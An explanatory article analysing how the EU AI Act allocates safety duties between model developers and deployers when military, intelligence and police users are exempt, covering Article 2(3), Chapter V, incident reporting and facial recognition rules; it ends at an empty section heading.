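# Should AI safety obligations follow the model or the use when the deployer is exempt?

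## What does it mean for a safety duty to follow the model or the use?

An AI safety obligation is a legal duty to look for, reduce or report the harm that an AI could cause. Legislators can place this duty on the company that trains the AI, the organisation that uses it, or both. The choice matters most when the law exempts the organisation using the AI. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may owe nothing under an AI law, and police forces often owe less than other users. Such an exemption usually removes the user's duty, but the developer's duty can remain.

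Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as central to policy on the most capable AI. They choose neither and argue instead for statutes that cover large developers as companies. Such a duty attaches to the firm rather than to any one model it releases. When the deployer is exempt, though, it works much like a duty on the model, because it applies whoever the customer is.

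### Models, systems, developers and deployers

A model is the trained AI itself, such as a large language model, and a system is the usable product that someone builds around one or more models. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training fixes) and the architecture. A system adds an interface for inputs and outputs and whatever else the product needs. They compared definitions from more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and from a search of 896 academic papers. They found many definitions of a system but fewer of a model, and many of the model definitions only described the model as part of a system.

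The distinction between model and use can decide who is convicted. In a Chinese case about the app AlienChat, discussed by Sun and colleagues, the court held the app's developers responsible for obscene material and cleared the underlying model, because components of the app had led the model to produce it.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes the same distinction. According to *Recital 97* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, and the rules for models still apply after someone builds the model into a system. Those rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The most capable of these are classed as having "systemic risk" and carry extra duties.

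The developer is the company that trains and supplies a model. The Act's term for this company is "provider", which also covers a company that builds a system on someone else's model. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* expressly includes public authorities and agencies, and excludes only personal, non-professional use. An army that uses AI is therefore a deployer unless another provision exempts it.

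### One model, four customers

Suppose a developer supplies the same general-purpose model to a hospital, a police force, an intelligence agency and a military command. For each, a contractor builds a system that reads long files and produces a ranking. The hospital ranks emergency patients by urgency, the police rank evidence by how reliable it looks, the agency ranks intercepted messages by interest, and the command ranks possible targets. The model tends to miss details in the middle of a long file, so all four systems share that weakness.

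The developer may well have tested for the weakness and know about it, but it doesn't know that a nurse on a night shift works straight down the list without opening the files. The hospital knows how the nurse works but has never heard of the weakness. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap more generally. Developers know their models' failure modes but not the eventual uses, while the organisations using the models know the use but may not know the failure modes. The paper gives three reasons for the gap: companies keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a company may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks appear only when parts from different suppliers start working together. A law that put every duty on one party would therefore hold that party liable for things it could neither know nor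 control.

Reed and colleagues have online platforms, banks and similar firms in mind. Their reasoning seems to fit a military headquarters at least as well, since classification is another barrier to sharing knowledge.

The Act's drafters relied on the same point. They wrote in the preamble that deployers are best placed to understand the concrete use and the people it may affect (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 93 Notification and information of persons by the deployer*). But some problems are easier to fix further up the supply chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a model that can reproduce sensitive training data, where one fix in the model is more reliable than separate fixes by every company that builds on it. The paper also points out that model developers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model has particular tools and a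 particular setting. The missed detail in the earlier example is partly a problem with the model and partly a problem with its use. Better training might fix it, and so might a rule that somebody opens the file.

### Duties on the model and duties on the use

A model-based duty arises when a company develops or supplies a model, whoever the customer is. Under the Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. These developers must also report serious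 incidents to the EU's AI Office and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

A use-based duty arises from what a system is for. Most of the Act's use-based duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, including the hospital's triage and the police force's weighing of evidence. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must stop using it and tell the supplier and the regulator. Deployers must also tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

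Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must generally also complete an impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* says the assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how human oversight will work and what happens if things go wrong. Developers couldn't write most of it because they don't know, for example, how many patients arrive at night or who is on shift.

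Some rules give suppliers and deployers different duties for the same harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to ban AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. A supplier breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result of its system and the supplier has not built in reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. A deployer with a lawful purpose may use a system even if its supplier neglected the safeguards.

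A deployer can also become a provider. If the hospital bought a general assistant and turned it into a triage tool itself, Article 25 would make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The original supplier would then have to hand over documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes, giving the hospital the knowledge it lacked.

The two sets of duties start at different times. Duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the high-risk rules will begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The National Law Review puts law enforcement systems under the earlier date. As of December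 2026, even the hospital does not yet owe the high-risk duties, so the comparison between ordinary and exempt deployers is partly about future law.

### A legal duty, a contract term and a technical safeguard

Suppose the military command wants its system to pick targets with no person approving each one. A statute or the contract with the developer might forbid it, or the model might refuse. People often call all three "safeguards", but a different party can remove each one.

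A legislature can repeal a legal duty or write an exemption, and a court can narrow it by interpretation. A regulator can decline to enforce it, but the duty remains. The developer and its customer normally can't cancel it between themselves unless lawmakers allow it. Under Article 25, for example, a supplier doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one.

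A developer's usage policy, its rules on what customers may do with its models, works like a contract term. It binds only the developer and the customer, and they can drop it whenever both agree. A patient or suspect on whom the model is used usually has no right to enforce it. A government customer may ask for an "any lawful use" clause, which sets the policy aside and leaves the law as the only limit. If that customer is legally exempt from AI rules, the limit has to come from other law, such as the law of armed conflict or a constitution.

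A technical safeguard is a limit inside the model or the service around it. Examples in the preamble to the 2026 amendment include training a model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Whoever controls the running model controls these safeguards. If the developer hosts the model on its own servers, the customer can't switch them off on its own. If the customer has a copy on its own machines, it can remove the filters and, with some skill, retrain the model. A safeguard takes effect without an inspector or a lawsuit, a great advantage over the other two. It can also fail, or block something harmless, because the model can't identify the user or the user's purpose.

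All three appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company's own account of its contract with the US defence department. OpenAI reports that it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the filters and other controls around its models. It also says it supplies the models only through the cloud, where it can run and update classifiers that check for forbidden uses. The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to conditions. OpenAI counts existing laws, regulation and policy as further protection.

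On that account, OpenAI can loosen the filters on its own, and OpenAI and the department can rewrite the contract together. Congress can change the statutes, but where "policy" means the department's own policy, the department can change that limit without asking anyone. OpenAI's discretion over its filters would matter little if the models moved onto the department's own computers under a later contract.

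### Three kinds of exemption

A scope exclusion puts an activity wholly outside a law. Article 2(3) of the Act, as given in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The agency and the command then have no duties under the Act. Because the exclusion covers supply as well as use, the Act's rules for AI systems do not apply to the contractor that built their systems either.

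A partial exemption keeps a body subject to the law but removes or softens some of its duties. Police forces must report serious incidents with high-risk systems, but they need not report "sensitive operational data", meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Article 26 refers police to a separate directive on police data for the rules on telling people that a system is involved in decisions about them. Some outright bans also have exceptions for criminal investigations.

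Secrecy is different because the duty remains but outsiders can't check whether it is met. Suppose a country required its intelligence agency to carry out a full impact assessment and then classified the result. The agency would have the same duty as the hospital, but journalists, courts and affected people could not easily tell whether it had done the work. The Act allows a milder form of secrecy. Police forces that use AI to identify people from recorded footage must document each use and report every year to the authorities, but they may omit sensitive operational data from what they disclose.

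The distinction between a scope exclusion and secrecy affects what a reformer would have to change. When a scope exclusion applies, a person may be harmed without anyone having broken the AI law, and only new legislation would help the next person. Under secrecy, someone may have clearly broken the law but the victim can't prove it, and appointing an inspector with a security clearance might be enough.

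The table shows how the Act will apply to the four customers once the high-risk rules begin, assuming that the agency and the command use their systems only for national security and military purposes. "Empty" marks a duty that the exemption removes.

| Duty | Who carries it | Hospital | Police force | Intelligence agency and military command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, document and secure the model; report serious incidents | Developer | Stands | Stands | Stands |
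| Check the finished system before supply | Contractor | Stands | Stands | Empty |
| Assess the impact on people's rights | Deployer | Stands | Stands | Empty |
| Provide human oversight and keep logs | Deployer | Stands | Stands | Empty |
| Report serious incidents | Deployer | Stands | Softened | Empty |
| Tell affected people | Deployer | Stands | Softened | Empty |
| Keep to the bans on certain uses | Deployer | Stands | Softened | Empty |

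The top row stays full because the developer also sells the model on the open market, including to the hospital, and its duties began with that sale. The case would be harder if the developer had built the model only for the military command.

Even the duties that follow the model depend on those that follow the use. The developer must report serious incidents, but it may learn of one only if the people using the system report it. If the model misses a detail and a patient is harmed, the hospital will have to tell the regulator and the contractor, as provider of the triage system. Either may then alert the developer. The military command will owe no such report to anyone under the Act, so unless the developer can monitor the system directly, it may go on testing and documenting the model without learning of the failure.

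## What does the EU AI Act still require when the user is a military or intelligence body?

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts armies, intelligence agencies and their contractors from its rules on AI systems that serve only military or national security purposes. A separate part of the Act, Chapter V, sets the duties of the developer of the general-purpose model inside such a system. Article 2(3) refers to "AI systems" without mentioning models, so what the Act still requires depends largely on whether the exclusion also covers models.

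### What Article 2(3) excludes

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, contains the current wording of Article 2(3), which has three parts. The first keeps the Act out of areas beyond the scope of EU law and preserves member states' powers over national security. The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as companies or public bodies place them on the market, put them into service or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third extends the exclusion to systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there only for those purposes, such as a target list that an ally's computers abroad send to a headquarters in Belgium.

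"Exclusively" is the most restrictive word in the military exclusion. A company that sells one product to both an army and a police force is not supplying it exclusively for military purposes, so the product must comply with the Act. The army may still use that product free of the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion in the Act's preamble. The supplier's duties therefore depend on every purpose it sells the product for, whereas the army's depend only on its own use. The army benefits from the supplier's checks without taking on any duties under the Act.

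The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. This summary is misleading because design is not the legal test. The Act does not cover an ordinary office assistant when an intelligence agency uses it to study a foreign army, but it does cover a system designed for soldiers when a city council uses it to manage traffic.

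The phrase "where and in so far" makes the exclusion depend on what users are doing with a system, so the same copy of the software can be exempt for one activity and regulated for another. The exclusion also applies "with or without modification", so an army doesn't have to adapt a civilian product for its use to be exempt.

The exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity. A private company that analyses satellite images for a defence ministry is as exempt as the ministry, but being part of the military does not by itself make a body exempt. If a military hospital uses AI to rank civilian emergency patients, its purpose is medical, and the Act should apply to it much as it applies to any other hospital.

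The Act does not define military, defence or national security purposes, which makes some cases harder to decide. During the drafting, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group, asked in its *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* whether soldiers who scan faces on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission are pursuing a military purpose. Recital 24 now lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a system back under the Act, which seems to settle the question for humanitarian missions. But the EU Treaty counts humanitarian and rescue tasks, along with peacekeeping, among the missions of the common defence policy, and the recital relies on that policy to justify the exclusion. Scanning faces in a queue for food aid could therefore plausibly fall inside or outside the Act when a soldier does it.

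### How a system comes back under the Act

A military system falls under the Act when someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. Recital 24 mentions civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement and public security purposes. Whoever uses the system that way should then make sure it complies, unless it already does.

Suppose the intelligence agency from the earlier example lends its system, which ranks intercepted messages by interest, to a police force for six weeks to help with a drug investigation. The contractor that built the system had no duty under the Act to test it, document it or write instructions for it, but the police force now has to bring it into line with the Act, possibly without seeing the technical files. A recital guides the interpretation of a law and can't create a duty by itself, but the words "where and in so far" lead to the same result. Once the purpose changes,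 the exclusion ends and the ordinary rules apply, with the Act's concessions for police.

The loan is easy to classify because drug dealing is ordinary crime, but terrorism is harder. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has defined national security as protection against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures or directly threaten its population. It separated these threats from the general risk of disturbances and serious crime, which belongs to public security. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that this line is very hard to apply in practice, because EU law defines public security in similar terms and intelligence agencies increasingly work with police. She also points out that a supplier can't draw the line when it puts a system on the market. For example, a company selling software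 that searches seized phones doesn't know whether its customers will use it to investigate smuggling or terrorism.

ECNL made much the same objection in stronger terms, calling it practically and legally impossible to identify in advance technology that will be used only for national security. Its example was Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which was nominally for national security but which police forces allegedly used as well. The example shows how a system can keep its national security label even when it is used for other purposes. The problem may not affect every system, since missile guidance software is unlikely to be used in a criminal investigation. It is greatest for tools that read, search and rank information, tasks that general-purpose models do especially well.

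### How national security entered the text

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia, which then held the presidency of the Council (the body that represents the member states), added an exclusion for national security in a compromise text. ECNL and the groups that signed its paper, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, objected that governments could revive banned practices by invoking national security. They proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy and making any national security exemption subject to EU law.

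The member states kept the wider exclusion. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position in December 2022, the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement in December 2023. The final wording also dropped "developed", so the exclusion depends on the purpose for which a system is supplied or used, not the purpose for which it was built. This widened the exclusion for armies that buy civilian products and narrowed it for police who borrow military ones.

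### What Chapter V requires of the model's developer

Chapter V applies to developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, provide a training summary, and give companies that build systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can ask for the technical documentation. Developers that release a model openly, with its parameters public, need not keep that documentation or inform those companies unless the model poses systemic risk.

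None of these duties depends on who the customer is. If an army's contractor builds a targeting system on the hospital's model, the developer still has to keep its file and publish its summary. It is less certain that the developer must give the contractor the information owed to companies that build on the model. That information is partly meant to help them "comply with their obligations pursuant to this Regulation", and a contractor that builds only for the army has no such obligations. But it is also meant to give them a good understanding of the model, which the contractor needs as much as any other company. A developer would have a poor argument for withholding a known weakness from a weapons contractor while disclosing it to a hospital supplier.

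The further duties in Article 55 apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The definition of systemic risk that artificialintelligenceact.eu gives alongside Article 55 includes foreseeable, large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. Developers must consider risks from the model's use as well as from its development. On a plain reading, a model's ability to help attack a power grid is a risk whether the attacker is a criminal or a soldier.

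Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission has assessed as adequate. According to a Commission FAQ, developers of the most capable models that follow the code's safety and security chapter should consider factors including how autonomously a model can act and how people may use it as an agent. A developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

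The code can't extend the Act to cases that the Act leaves out, and it doesn't give a developer the presumption of compliance that comes with a formal European standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Following the code is a practical way for a developer to comply, but any duty the developer has towards a model that an army uses must come from Articles 53 and 55.

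### Does the exclusion cover models as well as systems?

One argument for reading Article 2(3) as excluding only AI systems, not models, comes from the wording of the paragraphs around it. Article 2(1) lists developers of general-purpose models separately from suppliers of AI systems. Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which exclude scientific research and testing before release, refer to "AI systems or AI models", but Article 2(3) refers only to systems. Lawyers normally assume that a legislature intends such differences in wording.

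The drafting history makes it less likely that models were left out of the military exclusion by oversight. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the exclusion may simply be older than the rules on models, and nobody may have thought to update it. But in the Slovenian text that ECNL quotes, the research exclusions also mentioned only AI systems, and legislators later added models to those paragraphs but not to the military one. The Digital Omnibus also left the military exclusion in paragraph 3 unchanged when it amended Article 2 in July 2026, though this proves little because those amendments were mostly about simplifying compliance.

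On the broad reading, model duties also do not apply to the extent that a model serves military or national security purposes. This reading relies on the opening part of Article 2(3), which covers the whole regulation and not only AI systems. If the Act may not affect member states' powers over national security "in any event", this must limit Chapter V too. A government could argue that a duty on its supplier interferes with those powers when the duty would reveal what the government is buying or force the supplier to change it.

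That argument has some force, but it doesn't justify removing every duty. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it to hospitals doesn't interfere with anyone's defence policy. It is more sensible to conclude that the exclusion for systems doesn't cover models, and that the opening part stops the Commission from using Chapter V to interfere with national security. Much then depends on how the developer supplies the model.

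| Model that the army or agency uses | If the exclusion covers systems only | If it also covers models |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial model, unchanged | All Chapter V duties apply | Duties apply, except those tied to the military use |
| A government version by the same developer | Duties include this version | Duties cover the commercial versions only |
| A model that a company trains only for government | Duties apply if the sale places it on the EU market | No duties |
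| A model that an agency trains for itself | Probably no duties | No duties |

### A commercial model that an army also buys

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model as placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service, an API or a finished product that contains the model. The developer's duties begin then, and nothing in the guidelines' definition suggests that later supplying the model to an army could undo that placement.

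On the narrow reading, the sale to the army does not change the developer's obligations. On the broad reading, the developer still has to test, document and secure the model for its other customers, but it might leave the army's uses out of its risk assessment and might refuse to tell the AI Office about them. If the army and the hospital receive the same copy of the model, the developer could hardly train it carefully for one and carelessly for the other, so the army benefits from the work that the law requires for other customers.

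That benefit depends on the harm. Tests for missed details in the middle of long files would also help the military command, but tests of whether the model gives safe medical advice would not. The Act doesn't require anyone to test whether the model can tell a combatant from a farmer, unless the developer treats that weakness as part of a systemic risk.

### A model built only for government

Suppose a developer takes its commercial model, removes some of its refusals, trains it further on military documents and sells this version only to the defence ministry. According to the European Commission's FAQ, all versions that the same developer derives from one large training run count as the same model. On that view, the ministry's version is part of a model that is already on the market. The developer would have to include it in its evaluations and keep its documentation up to date, even though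 no civilian can buy it.

The developer could object that the Commission adopted this rule to give companies, which release small updates constantly, certainty about when an update counts as a new model, not to bring defence products under the Act. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, to accept the objection, the Commission would have to treat a version as part of the commercial model for every purpose except the one inconvenient to the developer, and the Act's text gives little support for that.

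The result changes if a defence contractor does the retraining. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the contractor would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The contractor would therefore have no Chapter V duties, and the original developer's duties would hardly extend to changes it did not make or order. The system around the model would also be exempt. An army could therefore receive a model whose safeguards a contractor had removed, and no one would have a duty under the Act to test that version.

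A model that a company trains from scratch for government is the hardest case. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", for payment or free of charge. Selling a model to a ministry is plainly a commercial activity, and the definition sets no minimum number of customers. The definition of a general-purpose model also applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". On this wording, a single classified sale could count as making the model available on the market.

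But Article 53 would then require the developer to publish a summary of the training content, with no exception for secrets. A company that trained a model on an agency's intercepted messages would have to describe them publicly. The opening of Article 2(3) seems written to prevent such a result. There is also less reason to apply Chapter V's duties to a model with a single customer, because the chapter is largely about models that spread through many products and carry the same risks into all of them. Still, a model powerful enough to cause a disaster could do so from inside one ministry. On balance, the broad reading is more persuasive here than it is for a commercial model.

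An agency that trains a model for its own staff is probably outside Chapter V, because it supplies nothing commercially. However, the Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing on the market if it affects the rights of people in the EU, as surveillance clearly does. The Commission seems to have had companies in mind, and it would be hard to apply the rule to an intelligence agency without affecting the national security powers that Article 2(3) protects.

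### When the incident is classified

Developers of models with systemic risk must report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Suppose the military command's system misses a line in the middle of a long file that identifies a building as a school, and the command strikes the building. The AI Office would learn of the failure only if the developer heard about it, had a duty to report it, and was allowed to do so.

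The developer may never hear of it, since the command need not tell anyone and a classified military network may give the developer no access to logs. The developer would then depend on its contract or the customer's goodwill to find out.

If it does hear, its duty to report depends on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers an incident or malfunction "of an AI system" that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules on fundamental rights. On the narrow reading of Article 2(3), the targeting system is still an AI system in the technical sense, so the deaths at the school count. On the broad reading, the Act does not apply to that system, so its failures can't trigger a duty. Neither reading makes every military killing reportable, because a system that correctly identifies a lawful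 target has not malfunctioned, and it would be strange to call the planned result an incident.

National secrecy law may then forbid the developer to report what it knows. Articles 53 and 55 require the authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, but this duty does not give them security clearance or make an unlawful disclosure lawful. The member state could also rely on Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The article protects states, not companies, so a developer would probably need its customer's government to invoke it.

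The developer could solve part of the problem by reproducing the fault with invented files and reporting the result, along with a correction, without revealing where it first learned of the weakness. The AI Office needs to know that the model drops details from the middle of long files, but it doesn't need to know about the school. Article 55 requires only "relevant information", so such a report could be enough. The hospital would benefit because its system contains the same model. But the method works only for faults that also appear in civilian material, and the public record would not show that people died.

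### What the Commission can enforce

The European Commission alone supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It has been able to enforce their duties with fines since 2 August 2026, as it announced when the duties began a year earlier. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let it demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

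The Commission can't yet use these powers on some models that look new, because its rule about versions also applies to the August 2027 deadline for older models. If a developer released a model in spring 2025 and sells a retrained version to an army in December 2026, the Commission may have to treat that version as the older model and wait until the August 2027 deadline.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems when the same company or group of companies develops both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The office can enter business premises, copy records, order access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a developer builds an assistant on its own model and sells it to hospitals, the office can inspect the assistant. If the developer makes a separate assistant only for an army, Article 2(3) excludes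 that system and the new powers don't apply. When an investigation in a member state involves access to a public authority's data or system, the national market surveillance authority must assist the office.

All of these powers apply to companies, so the Commission can't order an army to stop using a model. It could in theory order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, and an army might then lose updates, or the model itself if the developer hosts it. A government would have good reason to argue that such an order affected its national security powers, which would be the first serious test of the opening part of Article 2(3). The Commission would probably try to avoid that dispute by letting the developer withdraw the model from everyone except the army.

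### The Court of Justice and private companies

A separate argument that Article 2(3) excludes too much comes from two judgments of 6 October 2020 about laws that made telecoms companies help the security services. Privacy International concerned British rules that let the government order operators to hand over communications data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. La Quadrature du Net concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies keep such data about their users. Governments argued that EU law did not apply, because Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

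The Court disagreed, holding that a state can't escape EU law merely by adopting a measure to protect national security. EU privacy law applies to a state's requirement that private companies process data for the security services. It doesn't apply when a state intercepts communications with its own equipment and imposes no duties on companies, though that activity is still subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

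Vogiatzoglou draws on La Quadrature du Net to argue that Article 2(3) contradicts these principles. In that case, the Court confined the national security exception to activities that involve no private party, while the Act extends it to any type of entity. The Act exempts a company that builds a surveillance system for an agency, though on her reading of the case law the company's involvement should bring the work under EU law. She regards the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which prevails over an ordinary regulation such as the Act. She also notes that in 2021, after the Court had ruled against them, the member states tried to add a nearly identical exclusion to a proposed privacy regulation.

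One counter-argument relies on Article 4(2), which the legislators cite in Recital 24 as a reason for the exclusion. Alone, this is weak, since the Court had already refused to treat Article 4(2) as a blanket exemption. A stronger argument is that the Court was interpreting an existing privacy directive, which covered telecoms companies and set conditions under which states could restrict privacy for security reasons. It did not hold that the EU must regulate everything it has the power to regulate, and the Act's legislators explicitly chose to leave a field alone. The companies in the two cases were also under legal orders, whereas a defence contractor usually sells its product by choice.

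The counter-argument seems stronger on the validity of Article 2(3), but Vogiatzoglou's case is more persuasive as a guide to interpretation. The Court has long read security exceptions strictly, and it could do so here without striking anything down. It could require a supplier to prove that its system serves only national security, or refuse to accept a government's national security label for what is in fact border control or ordinary policing. It could also decline to read "AI systems" as including models. That would fit the judgments well, because Chapter V places duties on private companies and none on the state.

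Even if Vogiatzoglou's argument were accepted in full, the intelligence agency would have no duties under the Act when it acts alone. Only the contractor would lose its exemption. If the agency's system fell into one of the Act's high-risk classes, the contractor would have to test and document it before supplying it, but the Act would still not require the agency to keep logs or have human oversight when using it.

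She argues that data protection law already fills part of this gap. The EU's data protection rules also exclude national security, but the Court's case law limits that exclusion. In her view, those rules and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply if an agency's system runs on personal data that an internet provider or a police force first collected. That could help a person whose messages the agency ranked wrongly. It would do little for someone harmed by a system that processes no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU, as many military systems probably do.

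Vogiatzoglou also expects the exclusion to matter less in practice than on paper, because agencies often can't build AI without industry and a company may not find it profitable to make both a system that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. This is plausible for small suppliers with a few government customers, but less convincing for the largest developers. A defence contract may be worth a separate version to them, and a fine-tuned version costs far less than a new model. If they do make separate versions, the Commission's rule that all versions from one training run are the same model will matter more than the exclusion's wording on systems. That rule is in guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite without going back to the Parliament.

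## What do police and border agencies still owe under the EU AI Act?

Police forces and border agencies are only partly exempt from the EU AI Act. For example, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions, each with conditions.

### The ban and its exceptions

Article 5(1)(h) of the Act (Council of the EU, 2024) prohibits "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. This means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The ban covers streets, but also spaces that are privately owned or require a ticket, such as shopping centres and stadiums. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, whether a place is publicly accessible depends on the facts, so the police can't avoid the ban by putting up a sign that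 says it isn't.

Police may use live identification only when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes: searching for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; acting against an imminent threat to life or a threat of a terrorist attack; or looking for a suspect in a serious offence listed in Annex II that has a maximum sentence of at least four years. Under Article 5(2), they may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, although the cameras still scan everyone who walks past.

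The ban on live identification systems covers only their use. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that companies may still put these systems on the market. A company can therefore lawfully sell a police force a system that the force isn't allowed to use. Other bans in Article 5 cover sale as well as use. For example, no one may sell or use a system that builds a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet.

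### Permission from parliament and from a court

Under Article 5(5), the exceptions to the ban apply only in member states that have expressly chosen to permit them, so a police force that wants to use live facial recognition to look for a missing child in a railway station first needs a national law that allows it. A state can allow all, some or none of the three purposes, and it must send its rules to the European Commission within 30 days of adopting them.

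The force must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system in an EU database, and get authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. Article 5(3) requires objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate. The authorisation must also limit how long the search lasts, where it takes place and whom it covers.

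In an emergency, the police may start the search before requesting authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. They may also register the system late, but Article 5(2) makes no such allowance for the impact assessment, so a force that expects emergencies should prepare one in advance. If the court refuses authorisation, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. Deleting them can't undo an arrest already made, although the Act also forbids any decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

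The police must also notify the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) and the data protection authority each time they use live identification. A critic quoted in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* objected that police could send this notice after the search and leave out sensitive operational data. The objection is fair, but the gap affects later supervision more than the initial decision, because a court should normally have examined the request before the search began. The missing details matter more when a regulator is checking whether a force keeps making the same mistake.

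These rules don't bind every member state equally. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban on police use rests on the EU's treaty power over data protection. Denmark has an opt-out in this area and Ireland has a partial one, so the ban does not bind Denmark and may not fully bind Ireland.

### Hungary and the difference between live and recorded images

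In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches on child-protection grounds and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march was a petty offence, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Civil-liberties groups, including the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, argued that this use of facial recognition would violate Article 5.

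If the identification was live, the groups were right, because a petty offence falls far below the four-year threshold. But Hungarian police send still images to a central institute for comparison, so the government could argue that the identification happens afterwards. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the ban covers live capture and comparison, while separate rules apply when police search footage they already have. To prevent evasion, the definition of "real-time" includes "limited short delays", without specifying their length.

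Article 26(10) sets the rules for identifying people in recorded footage. Police who search for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation to identify a possible suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. They may not search footage indiscriminately, with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. These rules would make it hard to identify a whole crowd of marchers, but they don't apply until December 2027. If Hungary's system counted as identification from recorded footage, its use in 2025 was subject to data protection law but not yet to Article 26(10).

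Organisers estimated that more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June. The police later announced that they would not pursue participants, so there were no fines from the march that could have led a court to decide whether the identification was live. A year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum found that regulators had announced no enforcement action under Article 5 anywhere in the EU.

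### Duties that the Act softens

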